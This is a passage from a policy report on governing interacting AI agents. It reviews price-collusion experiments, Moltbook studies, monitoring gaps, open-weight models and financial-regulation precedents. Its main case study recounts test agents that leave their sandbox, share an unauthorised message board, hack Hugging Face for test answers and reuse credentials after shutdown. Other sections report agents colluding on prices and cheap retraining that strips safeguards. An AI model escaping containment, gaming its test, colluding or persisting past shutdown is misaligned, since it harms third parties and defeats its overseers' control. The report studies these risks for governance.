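| Monitoring and penalties | 1.82 | 6% |

The penalties reduced market division for all six pairs of models, but the ban had mixed effects. It lowered the average score from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

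The agents did not always comply, even with penalties in place. The program imposed 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or penalty. It punished firms for specialising and for dominating a product, and the score measures those same patterns, so the agents may have learned to avoid them without competing much harder. The firms' total profits fell by only 16%, and the fines probably accounted for some of that. The agents also received a notice each round about their status and how to recover from a penalty, which may have contributed to the change in their behaviour.

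Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how. The price that two patient agents charged fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, barely more than cost. The instruction thus eliminated high prices in this game, while a ban made market division worse in another game with the same model. A shop whose agent sold at almost no profit would be tempted to delete the instruction, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that an enforcement agency could check whether it had.

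Garra tested a warning, a penalty and an extra seller in the market that Fish and colleagues had used, with seven runs for each combination of measure and prompt. When the prompt stressed profitability and there was no intervention, the two agents' prices averaged 0.57 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. With the same prompt, a warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced the average to 0.24. A penalty that grew with past overcharging reduced it to 0.08, even though the agents did not know the rule and only saw their profits fall. But the penalty formula uses the competitive price, which a real regulator would have to estimate.

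The extra seller had the largest effect. It charged random prices near the original competitive level, and the two agents' prices fell below the competitive level for the new market. Adding a third AI agent did not help in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, where the price rose to $2.00. A new seller seems to help only if it does not join in keeping prices high.

None of these experiments retrained a model, so there still seems to be no direct comparison between retraining, a provider's strongest remedy, and a rule set by a market or platform. Such rules have so far been compared only with instructions, which the deployer can usually change. The penalties require someone who can see both firms' behaviour and take money from both. A marketplace or a regulator could do that, but the provider of one firm's model could not.

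### Conventions, marketplaces and fisheries

Agents can also develop a shared bias that none of them has individually. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents at random and rewarded both if they chose the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, but whole populations settled on one name. They settled on some names much more often than chance would predict, even where agents tested alone had shown no preference.

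A provider would have found no bias by testing single agents, but it could have found the bias by running the same game itself, because every agent in a population used the same model. The experimenters also showed that a convention could be overturned without changing the model, by adding enough agents that always chose a different name. This method might help a platform correct a bad convention or an attacker create one.

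A choice of name is harmless, and the experiment does not show how often deployed agents develop biases that hurt people. Reid and colleagues describe a related danger, "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents search for businesses, make enquiries, negotiate and buy. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so responding fast gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. Testing a single agent would probably reveal this flaw, because the tester only has to change the order of the offers. All the models tested had the flaw, so customers could not avoid it by switching providers. Providers could try to train it out of their models, or the marketplace could collect the offers and show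 them together in random order, which should remove most of the reward for speed whatever models customers use.

Experiments with shared resources go back to GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues described in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In one version, several agents fish in the same lake, and the stock collapses if they catch too much. Even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. Testing an agent alone would have missed most of the problem, because it would have had no competitors. All the agents in a given simulation used the same model, and many of the models could not predict how an agent's catch would later affect the group.

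Agents did better when the prompt made them consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. They also did better when they could talk to each other. The models are now well out of date, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current agents.

The benefit of communication depends on who is cooperating. It may help fishers avoid overfishing a lake, but it may also help sellers fix prices. Fish and colleagues cite a test by the company Andon Labs in which agents with other ways to communicate used them to collude. A platform therefore could not sensibly apply the same rule on private messages to fishers and sellers.

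### What a duty on model providers could achieve

The experiments support a duty on providers to test groups of agents. Testing many copies of one model may be enough to detect common-cause harm. Copies can reveal a shared bias that a single agent does not show, and the provider can run them without other companies' data. The experiments provide less evidence on whether correcting the model would then work, because the remedies tested were mostly prompts and changes to the group or market.

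The evidence is thinnest for compositional harm, in which harmless steps add up to a harmful whole. None of these experiments gives agents such a chain of steps, like the attendance records that end up raising a gym member's insurance premium. The nearest case is the driving test by Hammond and colleagues, in which one model had learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other to the left. A duty to test each model with copies of itself would not have exposed the problem, because two copies would have pulled over to the same side and passed. The two models had to be tested together, so providers would need access to each other's models, or someone else would have to run the test.

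Testing a model against itself can give its provider good reason for concern about strategic harm, because pairs of models from different providers divided the market about as much as pairs of copies of one model. A test that found no harm would be much less informative, because the same model can price competitively in one set-up and near the monopoly level in another, and the provider does not know which set-up its customers will choose. The provider could publish the set-ups that led to high prices in its tests and warn customers who use them. Preventing the harm would still depend largely on deployers and on whoever runs the market, since penalties worked more consistently than written bans in the one experiment that compared them.

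## What monitoring and incidents show about deployed agents

In the experiments, researchers put agents together on purpose, but companies rarely do so yet, even when they have many agents. Reid and colleagues talked to online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents, and concluded that "multi-agent coordination by design is rare". When a company does connect its agents, one typically sorts incoming queries and hands each to a specialist agent along with the full context, so often only one agent is active at a time. Coding tools do split a job among agents that work in parallel, but those agents all serve the same user.

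These consultations were small: Reid and colleagues thank ten people for them and describe the result as a snapshot of a fast-moving market. The snapshot also covers only what companies have planned, and agents can interact without anyone planning it. Employees' assistants already do so through shared documents, calendars and code. Consumers' agents are starting to use company services, so a chatbot built for human customers may end up talking to another agent.

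### OpenClaw and Moltbook

One such consumer agent is OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own devices and instruct through messaging apps. A private person can install it without the months of review that a company's risk department might require. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, cites reports of about 500,000 installations that were reachable from the internet in late March 2026, including more than 15,000 that attackers could have taken over by known methods. These figures are second-hand, and a reachable installation isn't necessarily interacting with other agents. But OpenClaw's security is designed for a trusted local machine, and many owners evidently run it outside that setting.

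Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents, offers more direct evidence of contact between agents. Most of that contact is shallow. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) counted 68,207 links in which one agent had commented on another's post, and found that only 1.09% were reciprocated. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) puts the rate at about 20%. It counted replies to an agent's content rather than comments on its posts, which may explain part of the gap. Both rates are low by the standards of human networks. Only 6.5% of comments received a reply, and the median agent had replied to only one other agent.

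*MoltGraph* (2026) suggests more interaction among agents. In one forum, comments by three agents were followed 97% of the time by other agents' comments on the same post. However, busy discussions attract comments anyway, so this does not prove that the earlier comments triggered the later ones.

The number of agents is also a poor guide to the number of independent parties. *MoltGraph* links 2,328 agents to a single X account belonging to Moltbook's creator, who made many of the agents for maintenance and testing. No other account is linked to more than four. *Form Without Function* (2026) finds that activity is more concentrated on Moltbook than on even the most unequal human platforms. *The Moltbook Illusion* identifies several topics on which humans had influenced all the content.

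Researchers could measure all this because one platform hosts every exchange. When agents meet through email or ordinary websites, nobody has a comparable record.

### What a provider's logs leave out

Model providers receive a great deal of agent traffic. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, and nearly all of them relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. This supports one premise of hub duties, that a regulator would only have to deal with a few companies.

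But a log of a model's traffic does not record what happened in the world. In the hinge purchase, OpenAI's log would not show whether the hinges arrived or whether the price was ruinous for either company. It might not show who wrote the supplier's replies, which could have come from a salesperson, an agent running on Google's model, or another OpenAI customer.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe both gaps in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. It collects expert views and does not measure how often monitoring fails. Discussing Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing how people use its models, they cite a caution that monitoring chats does not let anyone directly observe the full effects on society.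 They also quote a finding that developers do not know how their model is being used unless a deployer learns this, by monitoring use or hearing from its customer, and tells them.

Counterparties may not know that they are dealing with an AI agent. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Only seven published stable identifiers that a website could use to recognise them, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. The lack of identification also limits marketplaces, even though they stand between the two parties to a transaction. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent when it visited Amazon's site.

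Providers could close much of this gap themselves. Of the 30 agents, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent attached a digital signature to each request. The receiving website can check the signature against a published key. A duty to sign requests would let each side reliably tell whose agent it was dealing with, without requiring any provider to read more of its customers' traffic.

Logs can also be divided among several companies on the same side of a deal. HubSpot, which sells business software, lets customers build agents on OpenAI's models. The customer writes the instructions, HubSpot runs the agent and OpenAI runs the model. Staufer and colleagues conclude that neither HubSpot nor its customer fully controls or sees what the other contributes. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) likewise argue that agents widen the information gaps between model providers, the companies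 that build systems on their models, and deployers.

Deployers, too, often have limited means to monitor or stop the agents they deploy. Twelve of the 30 agents either gave users no way to monitor usage or only notified them when they reached a limit. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but on some business platforms customers could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

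Combining logs faces technical, legal and commercial obstacles. Rao and colleagues note that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent in a large distributed system at the same instant. Activity logs may also contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent, and a provider may have promised its business customers not to share their logs. Workshop participants also complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents. A legislature could change these rules and incentives, so they are a weaker reason to reject a hub duty than the technical limits. The participants did not settle who should do the monitoring or who should act on what it finds.

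Outsiders can check little of what providers know. Staufer and colleagues found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and 135 of the 240 entries on safety were empty. They used public information and corrections from the companies, only four of which sent substantive comments. A company with an empty entry may still have run tests, so a duty to disclose existing results could tell regulators something new without requiring providers to gather more information than they already do.

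### Who writes and maintains the tools

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard in which small programs called servers offer functions such as sending email or making a payment. Much of this shared infrastructure comes from parties other than the model providers and deployers.

For the UK AI Security Institute study *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected public servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery. Of 73,338 candidates, 19,388 passed the study's checks, and these offered 177,436 tools. Stein then searched the first month of each server's history for signs that an AI coding agent had helped create it, such as a line naming the agent as co-author or a settings file for it. The share of new servers with at least one such sign rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

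Stein considers the figure an underestimate because the method misses AI help that developers did not label. But a settings file does not show how much of the code the AI wrote, and part of the rise could come from better labelling. The figure also covers only who wrote the servers, not who maintains them now. A person or company may still be maintaining every one, though someone who had an AI write a server may understand its code less well and find it harder to repair.

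Traces of Anthropic's Claude Code appeared in 69% of the AI-assisted servers, about 3,800 in all. If Claude Code tended to make a particular security mistake, the same flaw could appear in the work of thousands of unrelated publishers. The supplier of a popular coding agent could therefore cause the same harm across many servers, even when the agents that later use those servers run on other companies' models. Anthropic could correct the mistake in future code, but existing servers would keep the flaw until their publishers updated them.

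Tool use is much more concentrated than tool authorship. Servers from registered companies such as PayPal and Google offered about 5% of the tools but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads that Stein counted. Duties on those companies would cover more than half of those downloads without applying to most publishers. The download figures are a rough measure of use, since they cover about a fifth of the servers and a download doesn't show that an agent called the tool.

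Stein's study also shows that a public body can learn something about agents without any provider's logs. The Bank of England collaborated on the monitoring, which found that the number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But the method works less well as agents switch to general-purpose tools, which grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. It is harder to tell what an agent is doing with these than with a payment tool, because a web browser can be used both to read the news and to take money out of an account.

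The operator of a tool registry can see each tool's code, but may not recognise which tools are dangerous. *After the Party* (2026) examined the registry of "skills", or add-ons, for OpenClaw, which nearly doubled in size between March and July 2026. Tens of thousands of skills showed signs that they could run commands on the user's machine and connect to the network. The security scanners the study tested caught between 22% and 61% of the skills they should have flagged, and a majority vote among scanners could not replace a proper review. However, downloads were highly concentrated, so an operator could cover much of the use by having people check the most popular skills first.

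### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using the agents to test the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they got online and looked for the answers to their test, which they guessed Hugging Face might have. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry in which the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had shared an unauthorised message board.

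In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its role. Its later technical report gives a detailed chronology and, together with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), shows what each company knew and when.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents' message board; they let the test continue | |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, and shut it down | |
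| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | |
| 8–9 July | Agents reach the public internet | |
| 11–13 July | | Agents break into production systems |
| 16 July | | Announces that it has contained an attack by an unknown AI system |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | A new alert starts an investigation | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and gets in touch | Confirms that it had already replaced two of them after the attack |

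Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion, through its own monitoring, which uses AI to sort security signals. It had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but could not tell whose model was responsible, or even whether the model was commercial or open-weight. OpenAI had records that would have shown whose model it was, but did not know that its agents had attacked anyone. When it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did so as a possible victim.

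The two companies made the connection by comparing credentials within a day of OpenAI's new investigation. An incident-reporting law that sent both companies' alerts to one office might have produced the match sooner, but only if OpenAI had reported its earlier alerts. The staff who handled those alerts did not think they were serious enough to stop the test. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board's significance in early July, and concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. So besides having only a partial view, OpenAI failed to act on information it had about its own agents, and a duty to keep logs would not have changed that failure.

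Each company could stop a different part of the attack. Hugging Face closed the way in, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines within days. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response. Hugging Face could not switch off the agents, but OpenAI could, and it blocked the test on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and 23 days after the first alert in June.

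Shutting down the models took longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, but then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. Switching off a model also does not undo what its agents have left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found access material from the earlier activity and used it to regain control of an OpenAI server. A duty to cut off access would therefore also need to cover cleaning up what agents leave behind.

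The safeguards on commercial models also hindered the victim, Hugging Face. It first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but they blocked its requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware. Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards. A law that required providers to block hacking requests could avoid this problem by also requiring them to approve trusted defenders in advance. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme for approved defenders.

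### From one provider to many

The breach was in one respect an easy case for central control, because one company ran all the attacking agents on its own models and in its own facilities, and could legally and technically stop them all. If the agents had belonged to customers of four providers, each provider would have had only part of the evidence, and no single shutdown would have ended the attack. The two companies in this case took a day to make the connection, but we can't infer from the breach how long four would take.

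In another respect it was harder than normal commercial use, because OpenAI had turned off some of its usual protections for the test. OpenAI says the safeguards on its released products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. If the company is right, the delay in July is better evidence of how providers supervise internal tests than of what they can see of their customers' agents. A duty that began only when a model went on sale would not have covered this incident.

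The breach shows that agents in separate test runs can build on each other's discoveries without instructions to cooperate. One agent found Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board, where agents in later tests could pick them up. Testing a single agent would not have revealed what a group could do by sharing discoveries. The harm also spread beyond the two companies. OpenAI found that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

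However, all the attacking agents came from one provider, so the breach is not an example of harm between different providers' agents. The Moltbook studies don't provide an example either, because they measure posts and replies, not damage. Stein describes the structural risks of agents, such as many withdrawing money from banks at once, as mostly theoretical and not yet materialised. For now, the better evidence that agents from different providers can cause harm together comes from experiments, such as the one in which mixed pairs of models divided a market.

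The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that such harm is not happening. Hugging Face knew it was a victim because someone had broken into its servers, but Rao and colleagues point out that a harm spread over thousands of people may be unobservable in any individual case. If two shops' agents, running on different companies' models, kept the price of a kettle a few per cent too high, no customer would have much reason to report it. Workshop participants also said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

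## Open-weight models and later modification

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they were running on its machines. Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. If the agents had run on downloaded copies of that model, Z.AI could not have switched them off.

### What a developer gives up

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A developer can keep the weights private and have customers send requests to its own service, or it can publish them, which lets anyone run a copy of the model wherever they choose.

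| | Model on the developer's own service | Published weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before release | Possible | Possible, but testers must also consider what others could turn the model into |
| Records of use | Every customer's requests and answers | None |
| Stopping one user | The developer suspends the account | At most a lawsuit for breaking the licence, if the developer can find the user |
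| Withdrawing the model | It stops for everyone | Existing copies keep working |
| Correcting a fault | The correction reaches every customer | Users may ignore the new version |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between closed and open-weight models with two OpenAI examples. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

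In the hinge purchase, suppose the supplier moves its selling agent from Google's service to a downloaded copy of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Google would no longer receive its half of the record, and neither would Alibaba. OpenAI would still receive the supplier's offers, because the furniture maker's agent passes them on. If the furniture maker also switches to a downloaded model, no model developer receives any part of the negotiation.

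A developer can delay losing control of a model by releasing it in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI co-wrote, reports that Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights last. In the hosted stage, customers' agents deal with other companies' agents while the developer still has logs and can withdraw the model. A law could require a hosted stage, but that stage would reveal little about harms that take longer to develop or depend on later changes to the model.

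### How much use escapes the developer

Nobody knows how many copies of open-weight models are in use. Alibaba says that people downloaded its models more than 3 billion times in the six months to August 2026 (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted only 942 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models from Hugging Face between late 2023 and March 2026. Usage was growing fast, and Alibaba may also have counted downloads from other sites.

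Neither number is a count of users. Hugging Face records a download whenever someone requests a model's files. An automated test that fetches a model every night therefore adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank that downloads the model once and runs it on a thousand machines adds only one.

Estimates of derivatives, the modified versions that others build from a model, also differ. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen. Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its site, with roughly 200 more appearing each day, according to its August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research. It counted 82,506 for Google's models. Many derivatives are only compressed or repackaged copies, but the count omits versions that companies modify and keep private.

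Open-weight models' share of AI use depends on which traffic is counted. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that they processed 56% of the text on Vercel's AI Gateway in August 2026. Software developers use such gateways to reach many companies' models through one connection. Mozilla put open models at roughly a third of real-world AI use, but only 4% of revenue.

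Gateways carry a great deal of agent traffic. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) found that agents' share of the text sent through its service rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November. But gateway figures miss companies that buy directly from a provider. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all the available measures "incredibly imprecise" and has not seen Amazon or Microsoft break down their cloud customers' use by type of model.

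Private use is the largest gap in gateway statistics. For example, they did not include Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to study the breach.

Pooling the closed providers' logs would often leave out at least one side's log of a negotiation, as even rough shares of open-weight use show. If a third of agents run on open-weight models and agents meet at random, both sides use closed models 44% of the time. If the share is 56%, both sides do so only 19% of the time. However, text volume is a poor proxy for the number of agents, and one side's log may still contain both sides' messages.

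### How far the best open-weight models trail

Open-weight models can do complex work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In October, its *Open-weight models* page put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. Epoch AI also had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned fixes for six releases into working attacks, at about $1,000 each.

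The estimated gap varies with the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Such comparisons are also a poor guide to the typical downloaded model, because about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading ones.

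### Whether built-in safeguards last

A developer can publish filters along with its model, but users can leave them out. Only the protections trained into the model stay with it, and further training can weaken them.

Researchers often report that their new defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile retraining. When other researchers tested these defences, the best lasted a few hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues, who add that even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost only tens of dollars. People have already published thousands of text models with the safeguards deliberately trained away.

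The damage can also be accidental. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. A shop that trained its pricing agent on past sales could therefore remove a safeguard without noticing.

Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data seems to work better, because later users cannot recover knowledge the model never had. Casper and colleagues find that this works best when developers leave out whole areas of science, though one attempt with gpt-oss had little effect. The method does not seem to give lasting control over simpler tendencies, such as using toxic language or refusing harmful requests. The model can also still use the missing information if someone supplies it in a document.

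Most of this research concerns deliberate misuse, such as help with biological weapons. There seems to be no published test of whether training against price collusion survives later training. Keeping prices high looks more like a tendency than a body of knowledge, so leaving material out of the training data would probably not prevent it.

A duty to test what a model could do after retraining would change current practice. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

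### Faults that every copy inherits

Testing before release is more promising against common-cause harm, which can occur without anyone removing a safeguard. Suppose the hundred insurers had all downloaded the model that accepts forged invoices. Its developer could not correct their copies, so testing before release would have been its best chance to protect them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies building on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, including vulnerabilities to attack and any ability to evade monitoring.

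Testing open-weight models before release is worthwhile because the market is concentrated. Lambert and Brand found that 69% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in February 2026 came from Qwen models, which Alibaba develops. A fault that Alibaba finds and fixes before release therefore stays out of a large share of derivatives. Its tests cannot find faults that others add later, and a popular derivative can pass those faults on to models built from it.

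Publishing the weights also has advantages. Outside researchers can examine the model directly, and an insurer that finds the fault can repair its own copy without waiting for the developer. A faulty update cannot reach downloaded copies until their owners install it, but old faults remain for as long as somebody keeps the old copy.

Tse and colleagues list correlated failures among the risks of open-weight models. They leave out wider systemic risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases those risks more than closed release does. Z.AI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but evidence of harm from interactions between deployed agents is scarce for closed models too.

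### Gains that come after release

Testing before release assumes that a model's abilities are largely settled once training ends. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) dispute this assumption in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. They identify three main sources of "non-model gains", which are improvements that do not come from a better base model.

Three things can make a model more capable after its release. The first is more computing power for each answer. With one such technique, a small Qwen model matched a larger OpenAI model, o3-mini. The second is the system around the model, such as tools, instructions or a team of agents (called scaffolding). Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown software vulnerability. The third is access to restricted assets, such as classified data,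 that the developer never had.

These gains affect closed models too, but the provider of a closed model receives the requests that its customers' systems send and can change the model or suspend a customer. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this, but it can watch public leaderboards and code-sharing sites for new techniques, as Goemans and colleagues recommend, and retest its model. If the results are alarming, it can warn users and hold back its next model.

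The alternative is to put duties on whoever builds a system that adds a lot of capability. Goemans and colleagues favour giving such builders some responsibility, but concede that they are hard to identify among the many companies building on models. Most of those companies add nothing dangerous, so a duty on all of them would burden many for little benefit, but a regulator can't limit the duty to those that add a lot of capability without knowing who they are.

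Critics can reply that the base model still sets the limits, since many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues agree that the model remains important, but they argue that cheap improvements let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the highest level does not rise. Their examples show that large gains are possible but not how common such gains are, and the researchers themselves call for better measurement. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and Google could benefit if some responsibility moved to system builders, although they want to supplement duties on models, not replace them.

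The pricing experiments by Bichler and colleagues support the general point for strategic harm. How competitively the agents set prices depended heavily on the set-up, which a shop normally chooses after the model's release.

### How the EU treats published and modified models

The EU's AI Act exempts some open-weight developers from part of its rules on general-purpose models. They need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free licence that lets others use, change and share it, and must publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid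 commercial use.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. Their developers have extra duties, including testing and incident reporting, whether or not they publish the weights. An open-weight developer can run the tests but will hear of an incident only if someone reports it.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add models below that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24, a little over half the threshold. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 with more than ten times the estimated training compute. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but the comparison suggests that a model can be nearly as capable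 as a leading one without triggering the presumption.

Someone who modifies a model can also become its provider under the Act. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2.5, the threshold would be about 1.9 × 10^24 operations.

Removing safeguards takes far less computing power than the threshold. Suppose an attacker spends $50 renting a chip that costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. That buys 25 hours, or 3.6 × 10^19 operations, about 1/50,000 of the threshold. Adding tools, or using more computing power for each answer, does not count because neither involves training. The rule therefore covers companies that retrain a model on a huge scale but misses most of the changes that Goemans and colleagues worry about. Other parts of the Act may still apply to a system built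 with the modified model.

### Repositories, hosts and cloud companies

Lawmakers could instead turn to the companies that help people obtain and run published models.

A repository such as Hugging Face can see the model files, the publisher's account and the number of downloads, but not what anyone does with a downloaded copy. It can delete a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes deletion as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Determined users can keep their copies or look for the model elsewhere. Finding the models to delete is also difficult. Hugging Face hosted more than 2 million public models by the end of 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026), and Casper and colleagues report that such platforms struggle to identify those that break their rules.

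For common-cause harm, a repository could be more useful as a source of warnings. Publishers on Hugging Face can state which model theirs derives from, and Casper and colleagues describe methods that infer a model's ancestry from its weights alone. With reliable ancestry records, a repository could warn everyone who has published a known derivative when someone finds a fault in the original, though it could not install the correction for them.

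Inference hosts, such as Together AI and Fireworks, run open-weight models on their own machines and sell access. A host has much the same powers over its customers as the provider of a closed model. It receives their requests, can suspend an account and can replace a faulty model for every customer using it, though contracts and privacy law may limit what it keeps or reads. Because it runs models from many developers, a large host may also receive both sides of a negotiation between two different models.

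Customers can leave a company that hosts open-weight models more easily than a closed provider, because they can run the same model elsewhere. If one host slowed its customers' agents to prevent a race, those customers could move to a competitor. A duty would therefore have to cover all the important hosts, including those abroad.

Cloud companies rent out machines on which customers can run their own copies of open-weight models. Goemans and colleagues consider monitoring these customers by checking their identities, scanning content for signs of misuse, and looking for unusual patterns of computing. They think the three methods would work best in combination, but doubt that scanning on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. Computing patterns might reveal a massive search for software vulnerabilities, but probably not two shops' agents keeping the price of a kettle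 too high, since setting a price takes little computing. A cloud company could still shut down a customer's machines if a regulator supplied the evidence.

Hosts and cloud companies matter most for the largest models, which take substantial computing power and expertise to run. Smaller models can run on a customer's own hardware, where these companies have no control. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A duty on hosts and cloud companies may therefore become much less effective at controlling a given level of capability about a year after that level first appears.

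## The record of central duties in finance and internet security

For decades, governments have put duties on central actors in finance, and some have pressed internet providers to take on similar ones. Researchers have measured what several of these duties achieved.

### Designating companies after 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks bought protection against losses on mortgage investments from the American insurer AIG. Each bank knew its own contract, but only AIG could add them all up, and it badly underestimated what it would owe if house prices fell everywhere at once. The US government committed up to $182 billion to rescue AIG because its failure would have passed the losses on to the banks.

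Lawmakers responded by singling out "systemically important" institutions, whose distress could damage the whole financial system. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, has published a list of about 30 such banks every year since 2011. These banks must hold extra capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do.

In 2010, the US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which consists mainly of financial regulators and is chaired by the Treasury Secretary. By a two-thirds vote that includes the chair's, FSOC can place a financial company other than a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve. FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds for doing so. The first is that the company's distress could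 threaten financial stability. The second is that its size, connections or mix of activities could threaten stability, even if the company is healthy. This second ground comes close to covering interaction harm.

FSOC has used this power on four companies: AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013, and MetLife in 2014. GE Capital then sold more than half its assets and relied less on short-term loans, and FSOC removed its designation in 2016. Designation probably contributed to these changes, though General Electric had other reasons to shrink its finance business. MetLife sued and won in 2016. The court faulted FSOC for ignoring the costs of designation and for not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble. By the end of 2018, no company was still designated.

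The record for banks is longer and more favourable. In 2021 the Financial Stability Board concluded that large banks had become more resilient and that the reforms had brought more benefits than costs. Two failures in March 2023 showed the limits of the reforms. Silicon Valley Bank was not on the global list of systemically important banks, yet its collapse alarmed depositors at other banks so much that the US government protected all deposits at the failed bank. Credit Suisse, which was on the list, still needed a state-backed takeover by UBS.

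Capital is the hardest part of this system to copy for AI. A bank's capital can cover a loss whatever caused it, but Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent. A provider could set money aside to compensate people whose medical records its customers' agents had leaked, but the money would not make the records private again.

### Regulating companies or activities

American regulators have argued for years about whether to supervise particular companies or regulate risky activities, whoever carries them out. This is much the same choice as between hub duties and ecosystem-wide duties. FSOC has changed its approach twice and proposes to change it again.

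| Guidance | Starting point | Tests before designating a company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | Individual companies | Size and other measures of risk |
| 2019 | Activities; companies only as a fallback | Costs and benefits; likelihood of distress |
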